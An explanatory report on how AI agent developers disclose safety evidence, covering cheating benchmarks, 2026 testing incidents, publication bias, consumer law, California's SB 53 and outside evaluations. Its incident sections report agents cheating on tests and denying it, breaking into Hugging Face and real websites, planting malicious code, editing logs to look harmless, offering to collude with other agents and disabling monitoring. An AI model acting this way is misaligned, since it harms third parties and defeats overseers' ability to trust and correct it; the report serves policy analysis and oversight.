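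Gray Swan's margins of error are wide. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the leading models is uncertain, but the gap between them and Grok 4.7 is clear. The results also depend heavily on what counts as cheating and how hard the tasks are. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK's AISI found that all five models it tested cheated on cyber tasks, and most did not admit it when asked.

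Even a perfect ranking of models would not show whether agent developers that disclose less have less safe agents, because most of them use other companies' models. HubSpot published no results showing how well its Breeze agents resist attacks, but Breeze runs on models from OpenAI, whose newest models cheated least in the tracker. Breeze might be safer as a result, or its templates and permissions might cancel the benefit. Porter's developer could disclose just as little and have chosen a much worse model.

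Gray Swan has interests in the outcome too. According to Faisal, it pays for the public evaluations itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's model came first in the cheating test. These ties don't make the result wrong, and Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection even though Nvidia is working with Gray Swan on 12 more benchmarks. But other evaluators should repeat the cheating test before anyone relies on its ranking.

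Developer size may explain much of the pattern, and so may the fact that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the weights of their leading models. Six developers are too few to separate these influences from disclosure. The tracker therefore offers some evidence that the companies that publish most also make better-behaved models, but almost no evidence that disclosure causes the better behavior.

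### Failures at the companies that publish most

Some of the most serious known failures of 2026 involved OpenAI and Anthropic, which had published more safety evidence than almost anyone else.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were exchanging messages, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were trying to fool the program that scored the test, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, rather than to steal answers.

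OpenAI was unusually open afterwards. It let the three investigators work on its premises for six days in total, and when they pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back and gave them more. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments. Their remit did not include OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs, or a later compromise of its infrastructure.

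AISI's incident with Mythos 5 happened later that month. The institute was testing seven models on simulated computer networks, and had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in ten of 122 runs. The worst was the attempt to plant malicious code in other people's software. The volunteer who reviewed the code rejected it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

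Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). The nine Mythos 5 failures weren't all independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The other five models took none of the actions, but they had too few runs to show that they were safer. They shared 44 runs, fewer than nine each on average, and a model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would have about a one in eight chance of getting through nine runs without an incident.

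The test results are hard to apply to products because customers couldn't buy the models in that configuration, AISI had not told the agents to keep away from real people, and an error in some of the instructions made the task seem impossible by legitimate means. But some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thought that talk of agents "going rogue" could obscure the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, was more worried because similar behaviour had appeared at several developers that had strong commercial reasons to prevent it.

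Anthropic also disclosed failures in its own tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes cases where the company told a model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had left it connected. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The same outside partner had built the evaluation in every case, and the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that released products have. Anthropic notified everyone affected. In its September assessment, it called the actions misaligned but narrow. It noted that its models had stuck to the exercises, never coordinated with other agents and never tried to hide what they did. It thought the misaligned actions were unlikely in ordinary use.

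AISI's incident is more worrying than Anthropic's assessment of the same model, Mythos 5. In the incident, an agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it, and left messages offering to work with other agents. Both accounts can be accurate because they concern different tests, but a reader who had only Anthropic's assessment would still have underestimated what the model could do.

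These cases show that thorough disclosure does not guarantee safe agents, but they are much weaker evidence that disclosure and safety are unrelated. All occurred in testing, with unreleased models or without the usual safeguards, and a start-up that rents a finished model may never run tests that could go wrong in this way. Disclosure may also have improved practice afterwards. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after the incidents.

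### Who looks for incidents and who reports them

The public learns about a failure only if somebody notices it and then reports it:

published incidents = tasks × failure rate × chance of noticing × chance of publishing

Suppose Heron's developer notices 80% of its agent's 500 bad failures and publishes all of those it notices, while Porter's developer notices 5% of its agent's 100 and publishes none. The public record shows 400 failures for Heron and none for Porter, although Porter fails ten times as often per booking. Statisticians call this detection bias. Ranking developers by published incidents would penalise those that look hardest for failures.

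Searching test records for incidents can take enormous effort. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 records from its cyber tests, and The Next Web later gave a figure of 481 million transcripts. Few developers would have the resources to search that many, and a developer that kept no transcripts would have nothing to search. Dividing four incidents by 481 million wouldn't give a useful failure rate, because only models with internet access could have attacked real-world systems.

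Even a careful organisation can be slow to notice agent misbehaviour. At AISI, the behaviour began on 25 July, but the security team didn't spot unusual data transfers until the 28th, through general monitoring not designed to watch the test. The team then stopped everything within about an hour. Stanciuc (2026) observes in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* that the behaviour came to light because someone was watching.

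Detection bias can't excuse OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, however. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and that OpenAI revealed its part in it days later. Hugging Face would presumably have noticed and announced the attack whether or not OpenAI was diligent. Incidents that outsiders discover are therefore better for comparing developers, though outsiders can't always tell whose agent was responsible.

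Delayed disclosure also distorts comparisons. If an agent leaks a customer's passport details in June and its developer doesn't disclose the leak until September, a researcher who counts incidents at the end of August will miss it, and the agent will look safer than it was. To compare agents fairly, researchers should record both when each incident happened and when it became public, and leave out the most recent months.

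Two separate searches for incidents can give a rough estimate of how many both missed. Suppose a company finds 20 incidents and outsiders find 10, with five in common. The company has found half of the outsiders' incidents, and if it also found half of all incidents, the total is about 40. The true total is probably higher, because serious incidents are easier for everyone to find. The method doesn't work for a developer that discloses no incidents, because there is no list to compare.

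Companies may also have a motive to publicise failures. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show how powerful the new models were. The break-in at Hugging Face led to an outside investigation and a lawsuit from California, which makes a stunt less likely. But a dramatic incident report still shows customers how capable an agent is, so a count of published incidents partly measures capability.

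### What drug companies left out

Drug trials are a rare case in which unpublished results can be compared with published ones. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must give the results of its trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whether or not a journal publishes them. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials, covering 12 drugs and 12,564 patients, with the published literature.

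| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published with the same conclusion | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have seen 48 apparent successes (94%), while the FDA, which had all 74 trials, counted 38 (51%). The drugs' average advantage over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the published articles and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so publication inflated it by about a third. The inflation ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

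If one of these trials went unpublished, that was strong evidence that its results were unfavorable. In the FDA's totals, 49% of all the trials were negative or questionable, compared with 22 of the 23 unpublished ones (96%). Leaving out the unpublished results made the drugs look more effective than they were, but all 12 still beat the placebo when Turner and colleagues used the complete data.

The evidence from antidepressant trials applies to agents only when a buyer knows that someone ran a test. The FDA had records of the unpublished trials, but no public agency keeps a list of agent developers' tests. If Porter's developer confirmed that it had run an injection test but refused to publish the result, the antidepressant trials would be a good reason to expect that the result was bad.

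The 11 trials that journals presented as positive show that published evidence can also mislead. A developer can mislead readers in the same way by choosing a favourable measure after seeing the results, and readers would need the original test plan to notice.

Turner and colleagues compared trials rather than companies, so they didn't test whether companies that withheld more made worse drugs. They also couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them. Agent developers can't blame journals for unpublished results, because they can publish on their own websites.

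### Polluters that disclose more

Research on pollution does compare companies with one another, and its results conflict. *The Relation Between Environmental Performance and Environmental Disclosure* (Patten, 2002) compared what 131 American companies wrote about the environment in their 1990 annual reports with their toxic releases relative to revenue. After controlling for size and industry, it found that heavier polluters disclosed more.

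*Revisiting the Relation Between Environmental Performance and Environmental Disclosure* (Clarkson, Li and colleagues, 2008) found instead that cleaner companies disclosed more. The study scored what 191 companies in the five most polluting American industries chose to publish in environmental reports and on their websites.

Both results could be right. A polluter under public pressure has a reason to write about the environment in its annual report, if only to defend its reputation. Clarkson and colleagues gave most of the points in their score to "hard" disclosures, such as measured emissions, which a dirty company can't easily imitate, and fewer to "soft" ones, such as a statement of environmental policy. The studies also looked at different documents, more than a decade apart. Marquis and Toffel later found that more damaging companies disclosed less selectively, but that concerns what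 companies publish rather than how much, so it doesn't settle the disagreement.

For agents, a safety framework or a page about responsible AI is a soft disclosure, and a failure rate reported with the number of attempts is a hard one. A study that counted safety pages could therefore find that more open developers have less safe agents, while a study of the same developers that counted test results could find that more open developers have safer ones. Neither pollution study can be used to predict which result is more likely for agents, because a factory's emissions are fairly steady from year to year, whereas a developer can replace the model inside its agent overnight.

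American law requires factories to report their toxic releases to a public register, even if the company that owns them never mentions pollution to its shareholders. Patten and Clarkson could therefore measure pollution from companies that said nothing about it as well as from those that did. Nobody has a similar register for agents. Gray Swan can do something similar for models, but to tell the office manager what Porter's developer has left out, it would have to test Porter itself, with its payment card and access to email.

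## When selective disclosure breaks the law, and what outside checks add

Under American law, Porter's developer has more freedom to choose what to tell the office manager than she might expect. A company can be sued for lying about its product or telling half the truth, but usually not for keeping quiet, unless a specific law requires it to disclose.

### False statements, half-truths and silence

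The leading case on silence toward investors involved Macquarie Infrastructure, which owned a business that rented out storage tanks, many of them holding high-sulphur fuel oil. A new international shipping rule was about to ruin the market for that fuel, but Macquarie didn't discuss the rule publicly. When it announced that customers were giving up their tanks, its share price fell about 41%, and an investor called Moab Partners sued for securities fraud.

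Moab argued that an official disclosure rule had obliged Macquarie to warn investors. In 2024 the US Supreme Court unanimously held that breaking such a rule isn't enough for this type of private fraud claim, as Justia's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) explains. The investor must also show that the omission made one of the company's statements misleading.

The Court called such a statement a half-truth. It defined half-truths as claims that "state the truth only so far as it goes" and leave out critical qualifications, as quoted in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab* (Baker and Dikkers, 2024). A pure omission is silence in circumstances that give it no particular meaning, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for "Pure Omissions"*. In the Court's example, a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake makes a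 pure omission, while one who tells them he had dessert tells a half-truth.

Under this definition, if nearly every agent came with a published injection test, a lawyer might argue that a missing test had a particular meaning. That argument would be weak today because only five of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index have published safety results. Companies must still follow official disclosure rules, and the Supreme Court noted that the Securities and Exchange Commission can still prosecute those that break them.

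Securities law protects people who buy shares, but they have to prove intent or recklessness. Customers get more help from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which doesn't have to prove either. Under the FTC's policy statement on deception, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and if it is material, meaning likely to affect what they do. If a company aims its advertising at a particular group, the FTC judges the advertising from that group's perspective, so it would consider how a reasonable office manager would understand Porter's slogan.

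The FTC has also dealt with a company that stayed silent about a danger. The FTC (1984) found that the tractor maker International Harvester acted unfairly, but not deceptively, by failing to warn farmers that hot fuel could spurt from the tank when they loosened the cap. The company's silence hadn't created a false impression, but it had left customers exposed to a serious injury they couldn't reasonably avoid.

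Applied to Porter, these rules would probably work as follows.

| What Porter's developer does | Legal category | Likely result under consumer law |
|---|---|---|
| Advertises that no planted instruction has ever redirected Porter, although two have | False statement | Deceptive |
| Publishes the four attacks that failed and hides the six that worked | Half-truth | Deceptive if customers take the four as typical |
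| Advertises trips "booked while you sleep" and publishes no tests | Depends on what customers understand | Deceptive if they reasonably expect safe unsupervised booking and don't get it |
| Knows that Porter pays fake invoices and warns nobody | Silence about a danger | Possibly unfair |
| Never tests Porter and never mentions safety | Silence | Usually lawful |

A disclosure asymmetry is therefore not illegal in itself, but Porter's slogan could still get its developer into legal trouble. The FTC's *II. Legal Framework for Commission Action*, part of its guidance on food advertising, starts by identifying what an advertisement represents to its readers. American advertisers must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. If customers understand the slogan to mean that nobody needs to watch Porter, its developer should have evidence of that before running the advertisement.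 But it doesn't have to publish the evidence, so consumer law can force a company to run a test without requiring it to show the office manager the result.

### Regulators and safety claims

Precise claims are the easiest for a regulator to attack. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals AI software that summarised patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general concluded was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain its measurements to customers. A promise to "take safety seriously" carries much less legal risk, because courts tend to dismiss such phrases as puffery, meaning vague praise that no reasonable buyer relies on. The law therefore gives a cautious company some reason to avoid publishing the numbers that would be most useful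 to its customers.

In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. The suit mainly concerns the chatbot's effects on users, including self-harm and violence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, 15 states demanded more transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

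California went further on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in and similar incidents. Misleading safety statements are a central part of his case. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The complaint alleges that OpenAI in fact broke its own policies and, for weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

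Bonta's charge is closer to Vaintrob's definition of safety washing than to the weaker form that Staufer and colleagues describe. He compares what OpenAI said with what it did, and doesn't rely on a shortage of published evidence. This makes the charge more serious, but harder to prove because he needs to know what happened inside the company.

He also accuses OpenAI of selective disclosure to his own office. OpenAI allegedly admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. According to the complaint, it responded to subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

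In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the break-in. Both sides could be right about the facts, since a company can publish a great deal about its most famous incident and very little about the other 80.

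The suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a court order, repayment of money people lost, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. No court has yet ruled on his allegations.

### What the new AI laws make developers publish

Legislators have recently begun to require the largest AI developers to disclose information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first American law of this kind, and New York's RAISE Act is similar. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company can sign it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

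| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main safety duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and with revenue above $500 million | Large developers, on a similar definition | Signatories with models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What the public sees | A safety framework and a report with each new model | A safety framework | Summaries, where they help to assess or reduce risk |
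| What only officials see | Incident reports, normally within 15 days, and summaries of risk from internal use | Incident reports within 72 hours | Full frameworks and model reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

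An operation is one arithmetic step in training a model. Illinois also has a law. Unlike California's, it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. They also note that the EU Code requires signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models, with some exceptions.

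SB 53 lets developers write most of their own rules. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in the AGORA archive of AI legislation, requires a large developer's framework to address ten topics, including the security of its models and its use of outside assessors. The developer decides what to promise on each topic but must keep its promises. With every new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part.

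A developer with less revenue has to publish only seven basic facts about a frontier model, such as its release date, the languages it supports and its intended uses. None of the seven is a safety result. The law penalizes only large developers, so a smaller one that left out these facts would face no fine under it.

All the required assessments concern catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that evades control. The five results that would help the office manager fall far outside this definition.

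California decided that even the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet the threshold for mandatory reporting under SB 53, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Of the four kinds of incident that developers must report, three involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth involves a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, and developers must report it only if the deception substantially raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

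SB 53 addresses half-truths by barring frontier developers from making materially false or misleading claims about the catastrophic risks their frontier models pose or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt, so an honest mistake becomes a violation only if the developer repeats it without a reasonable excuse.

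### A dispute over OpenAI's framework

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 concerned unpublished risk tiers. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that committed it to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, noticed that OpenAI had not published tiers for any of its next three major releases and alleged at least three violations, as Forlini (2026) describes in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

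OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and said the new document explained how its existing practices met legal requirements. But the Midas Project pointed out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of loss of control.

If OpenAI carried out the loss-of-control assessments but published neither a summary nor the results, it seems to have broken the rule on reports. If it never carried them out, it seems to have broken its own framework. Its best defence is that its other tests assessed the same risks under a different name, but the public can't check that without a document that matches the tests to the four categories.

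Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. The title page of Bonta's November complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance law but not SB 53, although the Unfair Competition Law allows claims based on violations of other laws. New York's law has not taken effect, and the European Commission gained the power to fine model developers only four months ago. So it is too early to judge how strictly officials will enforce SB 53, New York's law or the EU rules.

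The dispute also gives other companies a reason to keep their commitments vague. OpenAI opened itself to the accusation by promising specific tiers. A developer that had promised only to "consider relevant risks as appropriate" would have been much harder to accuse. Stelling and colleagues found plenty of such wording in company frameworks before SB 53 took effect, and the law does little to discourage it.

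### Agent developers that the laws miss

SB 53 applies to a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. Porter's developer isn't a frontier developer, however many people use Porter, because it rents its model. The same goes for HubSpot, whose Breeze runs on OpenAI's models. OpenAI has to report on those models, but nobody has to report on the templates, tools and permissions that HubSpot adds.

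A company that downloads an open-weight model and trains it further is a harder case. SB 53 counts operations from both the original training and any later fine-tuning, but it defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use. A start-up that uses little computing power to adapt someone else's enormous model is therefore probably exempt, though the wording leaves room for argument.

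European rules produce a similar result. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on a model provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Writing scaffolding doesn't count as training. The AI Act requires the model's maker to give documentation to companies that build on the model, so Porter's developer should receive information about it, but the Code doesn't require the developer to pass test results on to the office manager.

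The laws therefore mostly bind the companies that already publish the most. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make ten of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, and most developers of the other 20 rent models from other companies. The laws focus on model developers because a model capable of helping with a biological weapon could do more harm than an error-prone booking agent. But they do not close the disclosure gap among agents. General consumer law is still the main restriction on most agents.

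### What happens if good models need less computing power

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that were more capable than any earlier model, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He added that outsiders had usually overestimated how many operations the models used.

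This doesn't exempt Anthropic from SB 53. A developer that has trained even one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer, and Kaplan's "most" allows for at least one such model. But the law requires reports only for new *frontier* models, so Anthropic may have had no legal duty to publish some of its long system cards. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also refers to frontier models. The law would not cover a rival at all if it reached the same abilities without ever crossing the threshold.

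A fixed threshold covers less over time if developers keep finding more efficient methods. Suppose the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations in the first year takes 10²⁶ in the second and about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in the third. The law would cover the model only in the first year, though it would be just as dangerous in the third.

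Whether a developer crosses SB 53's threshold depends largely on what it counts. The law includes reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error after its initial training. It is unclear whether the law also includes the operations behind a larger model whose answers helped train a smaller one. Two companies could therefore count the same work differently and end up on opposite sides of the threshold.

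Outsiders can't settle such questions themselves, as their overestimates of Anthropic's figures show. The legislature seems to have foreseen part of the problem. By 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, but it can't change them itself. It must consider, among other factors, whether people other than the developer can verify them. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, to satisfy opponents, legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a developer by regulation.

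The European threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth of California's, so it would cover many of the models that California's misses. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities warrant it. Judging models by their abilities is better in principle, because the danger comes from what a model can do rather than how much computation was used to train it, but it is harder to apply because a developer can't know before training how capable its model will be. The most practical choice is probably a lower computing threshold combined with a power to add capable models, although neither would cover Porter's developer, which doesn't train models.

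### Letting evaluators into the building

Even with disclosure laws, readers depend on what a developer chooses to test. Outside evaluators can reduce this dependence if they choose the questions. Most have worked remotely, by sending requests to a model before its release. Charnock and colleagues want developers to host "embedded assessments", in which evaluators usually work in the developer's offices and have access similar to an employee's to systems, staff and documents.

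In March 2026, one METR evaluator spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The evaluator found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic had published more safety evidence than almost any other developer, but it couldn't have disclosed these flaws in a system card because it hadn't found them. Outside checks can therefore reveal problems that would be missing from even a completely honest document.

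The later investigation at OpenAI showed how much outside checks depend on access. The evaluators couldn't question the model involved in the Hugging Face attack or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly. There was also so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues describe four options for publishing the findings. They differ a great deal in what they offer a reader.

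| What becomes public | What a reader learns | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | That anyone looked |
| A statement that the assessment took place | An outsider had some access | Every finding, good or bad |
| A summary | The main conclusions | The evidence, and perhaps the limits |
| A detailed report | Scope, findings, evidence, limits and unresolved recommendations | Sensitive details that the developer has redacted |

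A bare statement that an outside test took place is more useful than it looks, because readers who know that findings exist can infer more from a developer's silence about them. On a product page, however, the same statement could reassure customers without telling them what the test found. Perplexity published nothing about the outside test of its Comet browser, so customers couldn't benefit from it until the testers described it months after the launch.

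Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The developer would see each report first and could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely embarrassing. Evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the removals affected the conclusions. The developer would then publish how it planned to act on the recommendations. None of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored promised evaluators such independence.

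The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting such assessments. Anthropic's Dario Amodei described his company's commitment as unilateral. These commitments are encouraging, but a company can withdraw a unilateral commitment without anyone else's agreement.

*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. The decision raised fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review the most advanced models, at a time of growing concern about how little that government had revealed of its own AI security framework. Anthropic was free to decline because the British tests are voluntary. The UK AI Security Institute did later examine a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2.

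A developer's refusal to let an outside tester examine a model is weak evidence that the model is dangerous. The developer might have refused because of a deadline, a security worry or a disagreement about terms, and might have given the same model to other testers. The refusal is better evidence that developers can choose which models outsiders examine. If they can, favourable outside reports have the same selection problem as favourable test results that a developer chooses to publish. Readers need a list of the models that developers withheld as well as the reports on those they submitted.

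Embedded assessments would also do little to help the office manager directly. Charnock and colleagues focus on how large developers use AI internally, but Porter's developer may have only a dozen employees and no internal AI systems to inspect. A useful outside check for her would be much smaller. A security firm would attack Porter on its default settings for two weeks and have a contractual right to publish the result.

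### Objections to mandatory disclosure

Opponents of mandatory disclosure worry about its cost and have already won some concessions. California legislators raised the revenue threshold in SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million and dropped independent audits that would have been required from 2030. For a company just above the new threshold, the maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue, so the fine would be a weak deterrent unless complying cost very little.

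The objection is stronger for a start-up. A rule requiring Porter's developer to write a 190-page card could take engineers away from fixing the product, and large rivals would find it easier to comply. But a government could ask small companies only for the basic facts about any testing, which Porter's developer could write down in an afternoon. Embedded assessments take more staff time, and Charnock and colleagues suggest reducing that time with standard contracts and a dedicated contact person.

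Critics also fear box-ticking, in which companies produce the required documents and change nothing else. The fear is reasonable, because a developer could publish all seven of the basic facts SB 53 requires without testing its model. An audit doesn't necessarily help, because the auditor in Illinois checks whether a developer has complied with the law and could correctly certify one whose framework promises very little. To prevent box-ticking, a law has to require developers to report test results, including the number of attempts and the settings, and someone has to repeat a sample of the tests.

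In *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and a dozen co-authors (2026) defend SB 53 on similar grounds. Developers know most about the risks, so the law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. Ziosi and her co-authors accept that governments could lock in bad policies by acting too early, but think that waiting could leave people unprotected. A disclosure law is a sensible response because it commits the government to little and produces evidence for later decisions. The checking is still weaker than the disclosure, and *Trust but Verify* calls for California to build up its capacity for evaluation.

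Security is the best argument against publishing everything. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers are much better off when they can see that something was removed. Evaluators can also examine sensitive systems on site, under tighter physical controls than remote access allows.

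Confidential reporting leaves the public less informed, though. Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the state will publish annual summaries, but these will combine the reports and leave out names. Officials may learn that one laboratory has far more incidents than the others, while its customers see only a total. The state could instead name the developer once engineers have fixed the flaw.

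Another objection is that disclosure gives prosecutors material to use against the most candid companies. California's suit lends this some support, since Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's own disclosures, including one about agents that had disabled their monitoring. Other developers may decide to investigate less or write less down. Liability for half-truths has a similar drawback, because a cautious company may respond by saying nothing unless the law requires it to publish.

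Regulators can reduce the problem by punishing concealment more heavily than failures a company reports promptly. In American aviation, pilots who break a rule by accident and quickly report it to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, and the reports help others avoid the same mistake. A similar rule for AI developers could give Porter's developer a reason to report the first fake invoice Porter pays, before the same trick works on the office manager. The rule shouldn't cover deliberate recklessness or stop injured people from suing.
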